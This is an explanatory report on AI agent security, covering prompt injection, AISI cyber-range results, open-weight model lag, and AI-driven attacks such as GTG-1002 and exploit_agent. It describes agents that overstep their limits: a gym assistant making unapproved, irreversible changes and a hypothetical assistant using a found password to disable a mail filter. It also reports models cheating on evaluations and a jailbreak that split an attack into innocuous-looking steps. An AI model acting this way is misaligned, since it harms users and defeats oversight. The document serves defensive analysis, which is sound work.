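# Security risks of deployed AI applications as models' cyber capabilities grow

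## What an AI application is and how it can fail

An AI application is a product that a developer builds around an AI model, together with its data, tools, permissions and users. The simplest kind is a chatbot. An agent is an AI application that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending email. Companies now sell agents that work inside people's inboxes, web browsers and programming tools. These agents read text that strangers wrote, hold their users' credentials, and change things outside the chat window.

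The models inside these products have become better at hacking. Cyber capability means a model's ability to find, exploit or fix weaknesses in computer systems. Such a weakness is a vulnerability, and a working method of using it is an exploit. Many publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of a year and a serial number and does not indicate how serious the flaw is. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker of the affected product has released a fix.

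How much harm better hacking can do to or through an application depends on what the application consists of.

### From model to application

A language model takes in text and returns text, and ordinary software around it does everything else. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes what is added to the model to build an application. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describe the product and its rules. Users have repeatedly gotten models to print their system prompts, and the software-security group OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. Retrieval software fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on information missing from the training data. The model can also call on programs known as tools,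 and software that Rescorla calls the agent wrapper runs them.

Suppose that Priya, who has an email assistant at work, types: "Read this morning's mail and set up a meeting with anyone who asks for one." Roughly this happens:

1. The wrapper sends the model one long text. It holds the system prompt, Priya's request, and a list of tools with a description of each: one reads the inbox, one checks the calendar, one sends invitations.
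2. The model returns a specially structured piece of text that names the inbox tool. Priya does not see it.
3. The wrapper recognises the tool call, opens the inbox with Priya's credentials, adds the emails to the text and sends the whole thing back to the model.
4. The model returns a call to the calendar tool, then one to the invitation tool, and the wrapper runs each in turn. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary answer, which the wrapper shows to Priya.

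The model only produces text, and the wrapper acts on that text in the calendar using Priya's credentials. A credential is a proof of identity, such as a password or an access token, and permissions are what its holder may do. Two assistants built on the same model can therefore carry very different risks if their permissions differ. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom make this their main concern in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), where they write that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. They give everyday examples, such as an email assistant that can write to any inbox or a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, not only those of the person asking. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up and relying on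 that result for every later action. Some developers add a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems, so that code run by an agent cannot reach the rest of the network. Sandboxes have vulnerabilities too, so this isolation can fail.

In step 3, some of the emails come from strangers, and their words sit in the same text as Priya's request. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker instead of the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The article mostly argues that the comparison with SQL injection is falsely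 reassuring. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, or train the model to give them less weight, and these measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C doubts that anyone will ever bring the odds to zero.

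He therefore asks developers to plan for a successful injection, which could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the application's tools. A single email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data shows that such attacks are practical. One rule, which he finds attractive for its simplicity, is that a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger cannot send invitations from Priya's calendar, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. Applied strictly, however, the rule would stop the assistant from acting on strangers' emails, which is what Priya asked it to do. A developer can reduce the conflict by having Priya confirm each invitation, though this makes the assistant less convenient.

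### What better hacking changes

Cyber capability bears on an application in four ways.

Attackers can use a capable model against the application. The wrapper, the tools and the login page are ordinary software with ordinary vulnerabilities, and Rescorla considers current models very effective at finding and exploiting those. Companies that host models train them to refuse such work, which he rates as modestly effective. This training does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain to remove the refusals, and keep. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the view of its members, the large developers. Their safety policies converge on two warning signs: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run an entire attack without human involvement.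 The forum concedes that "significantly" has no agreed definition, and that the policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, who may be able to do the most harm.

A hijacked application also contains a more capable model than it used to. David C's worst case is about an attacker gaining an assistant's tools, but the attacker still needs to know how to use them. If the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, the attacker may gain that skill too. An assistant that can run code could then search the firm's network for further weaknesses, whereas a weaker model with the same permissions would have reached only the mailbox. The six agencies compare a compromised agent to a disloyal employee, who can copy data out or disable defences while appearing to work normally. In their hypothetical example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and inherits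 the agent's access to contracts and payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges uses to do what they could not do directly.

Even without an attacker, an agent that goes astray can do more damage if it knows how to get past controls. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had asked for neither. The directorate called this specification gaming, meaning that an agent satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its intention, and listed the ability to exploit vulnerabilities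 among the factors that make such behaviour more likely. Its notice contains no technical account of the incident, so it is unclear how much hacking skill the assistant needed. Rescorla points out that a tool call is just more model output, so a model that sometimes writes wrong sentences will sometimes write wrong tool calls.

Defenders benefit too. The Frontier Model Forum observes that finding a vulnerability takes the same work whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it, and the directorate advises anyone who runs an online service to scan their own software, using AI among other tools. Whether this offsets the attackers' gains is disputed. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. One reason he may be right is that an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender still has to write a fix, test it and persuade thousands of customers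 to install it. Scanning and patching also do not remove prompt injection.

### Accident, negligence and attack

Security teams have long classified the harm employees do by intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out the usual scheme. An intentional insider acts to harm the organisation, for gain or out of a grievance. A negligent insider is careless, and generally knows the security policy but chooses to ignore it, for example by holding the door for a stranger or dismissing a prompt to install an update. An accidental insider makes a mistake, such as mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. CISA adds that organisations can reduce accidents but cannot prevent them all.

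The terms need some adjustment before they fit AI applications:

- An adversarial failure is harm that someone intended and caused by attacking or misusing an AI application.
- A negligent failure is harm that a responsible person or organisation could have foreseen and prevented with reasonable care. An attacker may or may not be involved.
- An accidental failure is harm that no one intended and that reasonable care would not have prevented.

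Negligence in this sense is wider than CISA's, since a company that never wrote a policy has none to ignore and may still have been careless. (Negligence as a legal claim is another matter, with elements of its own.)

Even for employees, the categories of insider threat overlap. CISA counts opening an infected attachment in a phishing email as an accident, which it is for the employee, but whoever wrote the email meant to do harm. *Insider Threats*, a page from New Jersey's cyber security agency, NJCCIC, lists "falling victim to a social engineering attack" under two different headings. It also leaves misaddressed emails out of its accidental category, while CISA includes them in its own. These problems arise mainly because both agencies sort people by state of mind, and an incident usually involves several people in different states of mind. An AI application involves even more people, since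 one company may supply the model, another may build the product, a customer sets the permissions, an employee types the request, and a stranger writes the email.

It also adds an agent, which does not fit the scheme. CISA defines an insider as a person. The agency issued a revised guide to insider threats in September 2026, and the trade press disagrees about what its AI section covers. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the section includes employees who poison training data or leak information through unapproved AI tools. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that it covers only AI that outsiders use to deceive staff, and not the risk from agents themselves. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that agents belong in the category of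 insiders. His company sells products for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in that view. But the six agencies made the same comparison, and he is right that malice, a mistake and a stolen account look much alike from outside when the credentials are genuine.

A failure can be classified by asking whether someone intended harm, whether those responsible took reasonable care, and whether the agent exceeded its authority. These three questions work better than three exclusive categories because the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

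Authority here means what the people entitled to instruct the agent have asked or allowed it to do. It often differs from the agent's permissions, which are what the software lets it do. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and can write to every file on the company's machines. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs and does so, although nobody with authority over them asked it to.

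### One incident in four versions

A small accountancy firm lets an email assistant handle routine client mail. The assistant sends a client's payroll file to the wrong person outside the firm.

In the first version, that person is a thief who hid an instruction in an email disguised as a supplier's invoice. The firm had let the assistant send any file to anyone without human approval, against the vendor's written advice. The assistant then did something that nobody entitled to instruct it wanted. The failure is adversarial because the thief intended harm and negligent because the firm did not take reasonable care, so there is no benefit in choosing only one label.

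If the firm had instead required a clerk to approve every outgoing attachment, and the thief had bypassed this check with a zero-day in the assistant's software, the firm would have taken reasonable care. Whether the vendor had also done so would depend on how well it had tested the product, so care has to be assessed separately for each responsible party.

The file can also go to the wrong person when there is no thief and the approval rule is in place. The clerk asks the assistant to send the file to Mr Martin. The client list has two Mr Martins at related companies, the assistant picks the wrong one, and the clerk looks at the name and approves. This is an accident. Nobody intended harm and the precautions were sensible, but the assistant did its job badly.

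In the last version, the clerk again approves the wrong Mr Martin, but the firm's mail filter blocks the payroll file. The assistant finds an administrator's password in an old message and uses it to switch the filter off. This is a misaligned action, meaning an action by an agent that goes against its instructions or authorised task without an attacker having caused it. The firm had left the password in a mailbox that the assistant could read. Few people would say this showed a lack of reasonable care with the assistant if the model was too weak to use the password, but it would be hard to deny if the model was known to use passwords it found. The firm's conduct is the same in both cases, and only the model's cyber capability changes what a careful firm should have foreseen.

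| Version | Did someone intend harm? | Did the firm take reasonable care? | Did the agent exceed its authority? | Labels that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief, no approval rule | Yes | No | Yes | Adversarial, negligent |
| Thief with a zero-day, approval rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adversarial |
| Two Mr Martins | No | Yes | No | Accidental |
| Assistant switches off the filter | No | Depends on what was foreseeable | Yes | Misaligned action; accidental or negligent |

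### Expected loss

The three questions are about what kind of failure took place. How much failure to expect is a matter of arithmetic, at least in principle:

expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Risk analysts have broken risk down this way for years. Van Haren's *The Open FAIR Body of Knowledge*, a pocket guide to a standard method, splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. It then splits the frequency of losses into how often threats arrive and how vulnerable the target is. For failures without an attacker, "attempts" means the number of tasks an agent carries out, and "succeeds" means "goes wrong".

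In an invented example of how these terms interact, a firm receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, 1 in 100 hijacks its assistant, and each hijacking costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. Attackers then get a better model, send five times as many emails and succeed twice as often, which raises the expected loss to $2 million. The firm responds by cutting the assistant's permissions, so that a hijacking exposes one mailbox instead of the file server and costs $1,000. The expected loss falls to $100,000, half the original figure, even though each hostile email is now twice as likely to succeed. The example supports the agencies' insistence on permissions and David C's advice to limit the damage.

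Cyber capability can change all three terms. It raises the number of attempts when it lets unskilled people attack, or lets one skilled person run many attacks at once. It raises the chance of success when attackers find flaws first, and lowers it when defenders do. It raises the loss per success when a hijacked or straying agent can reach more than its permissions were meant to allow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach. Each of its nine risk models breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the probability of success and the harm. The results suggest that AI makes attacks succeed more often, run faster and reach more targets.

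Breaking an attack into steps matters because the steps' chances of success multiply. If an attack needs five steps and each independently works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 33% of the time. If each step works 95% of the time, the whole attack works about 77% of the time. A modest improvement in a model's reliability at single tasks can more than double the success rate of a long attack.

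The formula treats attempts as separate events with a fixed chance of success, but real attackers learn from their failures. It also produces an average, which hides the risk that one flaw could expose thousands of firms in the same week if they all buy the same assistant. The larger problem is finding numbers to put into the formula. A laboratory can measure how well a model hacks a test system, but estimating its chance of success against a defended company takes a good deal of judgement, and estimating the loss in dollars takes even more. The Frontier Model Forum lists how test performance translates into risk among the questions its members have yet to answer.

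## How the UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests the most advanced AI models, often before release. Its results are some of the most detailed public evidence on how often attacks run by a model succeed. Because the results come from test systems, they provide only some of the inputs to the expected-loss formula. AISI relies mainly on cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks safely, and on the cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a set reliability.

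### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI's earlier tests used simpler capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Marking is easy because the model either returns the flag or doesn't. Cybench, a public benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2024, consists of 40 such tasks from four hacking competitions. It measures whether a model can solve short, isolated security problems.

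Benchmarks of this kind saturate because the tasks stay the same while the models improve, until the best models solve nearly everything and the scores no longer separate them. AISI grades its own tasks from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month, succeeded 73% of the time at that level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later AISI figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The gap between the two models is smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview's two scores, so it is a weak basis for ranking them.

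These tasks also test one skill at a time. To break into a company, an attacker has to use dozens of skills in sequence on many machines and remember what they learned on earlier ones.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers arranged the vulnerabilities so that the attack can be completed. A run stops after 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

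In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, finished none of its 10 runs. AISI also gives partial credit by counting the steps completed in each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch reports 2 successes in 10 runs from its first evaluation, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports 3 in 10. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By May AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones twice as often as the April version. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial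 control systems. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure didn't show how well it could attack the industrial part.

| Model | Range | Runs finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5, May figure | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | about 22 of 32 |
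| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | not given |

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% with 6 in 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview may well be better, but luck could explain a good part of the difference. GPT-5.5's one additional success between reports is very weak evidence of improvement.

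Models also got further when they could use more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit. A score on The Last Ones therefore applies to a particular token budget, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens could expect better results.

Two ranges are also a narrow basis for conclusions about networks in general. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a system that builds ranges automatically by linking single-vulnerability exercises. The system produced 1,148 ranges covering 287 attack chains. The leading agents did far better at the early break-ins than at extending an attack from one part of a network to the next. This supports AISI's decision to test long attacks separately from short tasks.

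### The cyber time horizon

A range shows how far a model gets in one attack. To compare models over several years, AISI uses its short tasks to measure how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable.

AISI assigns each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI runs the model on every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often it succeeds. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so a falling curve can describe the results. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 80% for AISI.

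METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work, uses a logistic curve. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. Take an invented model with h = 4 hours and b = 1:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
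|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. In general, the chance of success is 80% when (t / h)^b equals 0.25. If b were 0.5 instead of 1, the chance of success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer. The 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. A time horizon is therefore not much use without its reliability level.

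AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is the time a person would need, and the model may take more or less. The figure applies only to tasks similar to those in AISI's set, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

### From doubling time to yearly growth

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date and reports how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). If the horizon doubles every d months, then:

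growth per year = 2^(12 / d)

A doubling time of 8 months means multiplying by about 2.8 each year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months means multiplying by about 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth would lead to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Reaching 8 hours, a full working day, would take a little over three years at the slower rate and a little under two at the faster one.

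An independent estimate of the doubling time falls between the two. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus measured time horizons at 50% reliability, so they are longer than AISI's, but the doubling times are easier to compare. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results for software tasks.

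| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software results, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimates show that growth has been fast and has sped up, but they differ on the exact rate. AISI checked whether its February figure depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even within that range, yearly growth varies from 5.3 to 7.6 times.

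Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI had partly run out of tasks that were hard enough. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time and the sixth whenever AISI removed the token limit. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. When it fails almost none, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 fit the data about equally well. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because the models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what an attacker could do with the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on a range.

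In an AISI study that The Decoder reported, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models sometimes cheated by taking shortcuts or breaking the rules, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. How an evaluator scores these runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours on software tasks when cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers the longer figure far outside the range that its tasks can measure.

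### From simulated networks to real ones

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. It has no active defenders, it lacks common defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so results there can overstate a model's skill. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

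Epoch AI, a research institute, describes how sceptics have replied to the alarm over Mythos Preview. They point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks, and its launch did not bring a catastrophe. This is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of damage. It is weaker evidence against the scores themselves, because a real attacker must also get past the model's safeguards, gain a first foothold and avoid detection, and The Last Ones leaves out all three.

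AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. These included separate domains for the corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on individual machines. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain. The designers did not build in a route to it, so a model had to find its own.

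Two OpenAI models have solved Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Zero Energy can no longer rank the best models because they always pass it, which is the same problem Cybench has.

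Some features of the test inflated the result. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put behind further barriers, although the models still had no login credentials. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well on the simulated machines. No person or AI system was watching for intruders. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

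Other features of the test may understate what the models could do against real companies. AISI ran the models without internet access, and it thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that it had tightened its internet controls that autumn, after agents in an earlier test acted against real people outside their task.) Zero Energy also lacked the careless users and forgotten old systems found in real companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network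 may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

His assessment seems about right. Zero Energy is good evidence that careful configuration alone will not keep out such a model, at least one that starts near the inside. It provides very little evidence about how the model would do against defenders who are looking for it. A 15-hour attack gives overnight security staff plenty of time to notice something, but many companies have no such staff. AISI plans to strengthen the range's network isolation and to test models from both outside and inside the network, which would address the starting position. Human defenders are harder to include in a repeatable test because they get tired and learn from the previous run.

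### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards and other restrictions on a dangerous closed model protect people only until an open-weight model of similar ability appears. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. The model's developer also cannot watch for misuse or ban customers.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. AISI compares each open-weight model with the closed models that perform about as well and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, which puts it 4 months behind. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly 7 months. For open-weight models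 released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best open-weight model can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the best closed model can. A skilled attacker would notice the difference, but it may not matter to someone attacking a badly maintained server.

The longer lag on The Last Ones could mean that open-weight models are worse at long attacks than at short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI treats this evidence as weaker because the institute has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

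The open-weight models are cheaper to run. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would not help if they all stalled at the same step, but they would help a great deal in an attack on thousands of weak targets.

AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's April jump. Later evidence is mixed. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months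 earlier.

Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag for at least one skill. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for a part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of open ones, and writing browser exploits is only one part of an attack. Still, the results suggest that Mythos Preview had at most a small advantage left on that benchmark.

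Defenders with early access to a closed model can use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking ability comparable to that of the Astra models in 2027, and he advises organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. If a company reviews its assessment only once a year, the whole interval between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent could fall between two reviews.

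## Attackers who use AI agents, from Claude Code to exploit_agent

In mid-September 2025, about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It traced the activity to a group of spies it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code against real organisations.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

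Claude Code lets a model run commands and other programs on a user's behalf. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) summarises the account that Anthropic published that November. The attackers jailbroke the model, meaning that they got it to act against its safety training, so they did not have to break into Claude Code itself. They presented the mission as routine security testing and divided it into small steps that each looked legitimate. This trick is hard to rule out because companies do hire testers to scan their networks and try exploits, and a request for one scan doesn't show whether the target has agreed to it.

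The operators used the agent against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude scanned networks, wrote and tested exploits, collected credentials and organised the stolen data. People intervened only a few times in each attempt, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. If the operators' time were the only limit, a group that did 10% to 20% of the work could run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported false results, including passwords it had made up, and checking them takes time.

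The attackers breached a small number of their targets. Anthropic notified the affected organisations but did not name those breached, so outsiders can't ask the victims what happened. The figure of 80% to 90% is also Anthropic's own, and a share of the work is weak evidence of who supplied the skill, because choosing which network to enter may matter more than running a thousand scans. The disclosure is more believable because it embarrassed Anthropic, but it also advertised Claude's capabilities.

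The campaign is therefore decent evidence that a state-backed group got a commercial agent to do most of the work of an intrusion. It is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's prediction that small groups with few resources will soon be able to do the same. The failure was adversarial, but it is less clear whether Anthropic also took reasonable care. Anthropic caught the campaign, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

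### How exploit_agent works

Anthropic could see GTG-1002's activity because the group was using its product. A year later, on 16 November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, reported on exploit_agent in the latest edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its analysts had found the system on a staging server, a machine for preparing attacks, that someone had left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes it as a group of agents connected to several leading commercial models and to models running locally. If one company closed the operator's account, the operator could still use the other models.

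The system goes through four steps:

1. When the maker of a popular web application announces a patch, an update that fixes a flaw, the system compares the code from before and after.
2. It analyses the differences to infer which flaw the maker fixed.
3. It drafts an exploit for that flaw.
4. It launches the exploit without asking a person to approve it.

Suppose an update to online-shop software adds a check that customers are asking for their own invoices. The added lines reveal that earlier versions lacked the check, and every shop that has not updated still lacks it. Security specialists call a known flaw like this an n-day and an unknown one a zero-day. Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) reports Google's explanation that exploiting n-days is more efficient than looking for zero-days because the attacker has much less material to examine, such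 as two versions of the code, the update notes and any published research.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are programs for controlling a web server remotely. Other scripts removed web shells that rival attackers had planted. The victim data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian. One described the model keys as for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system.

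### Google's "first"

TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* and Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, both present what Google found as the first attack of its kind. Google claims only that it is the first that Google itself has seen. GTIG wrote that it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". Kelli Vanderlee, a GTIG analyst, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that it was the first example "that we identified". As of its previous quarterly report, GTIG had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The software's maker had also already found and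 fixed the flaw in this case, so "discovery" overstates what was automated.

Google observed a working system, stolen data and a set of scripts, all on one server. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not give the number of victims, identify the operator, or explicitly establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent had been used to steal any of the data. Vanderlee went further, telling Information Age that the attacker had automated exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Google could settle the question by publishing evidence that ties a particular break-in to the system, if it has any.

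Google's own threat scale also conflicts with the headlines. Enikos' *Google* reports that GTIG puts the current threat at Stage 5, in which AI runs several stages of an attack with at least one human operator. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* adds that GTIG expects attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, which implies that they had not yet arrived. Google itself encouraged the headlines with its announcement *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which also promotes its AI defence product. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful, telling Information Age that the system was set up to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

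### The Cairn campaign

Better evidence of successful break-ins comes from a month earlier. Reuters' *Exclusive-How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reports that in October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen installations of Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents working on a problem. Hackers were using the installations and had accidentally left them exposed, so Fagerland could watch the hackers work.

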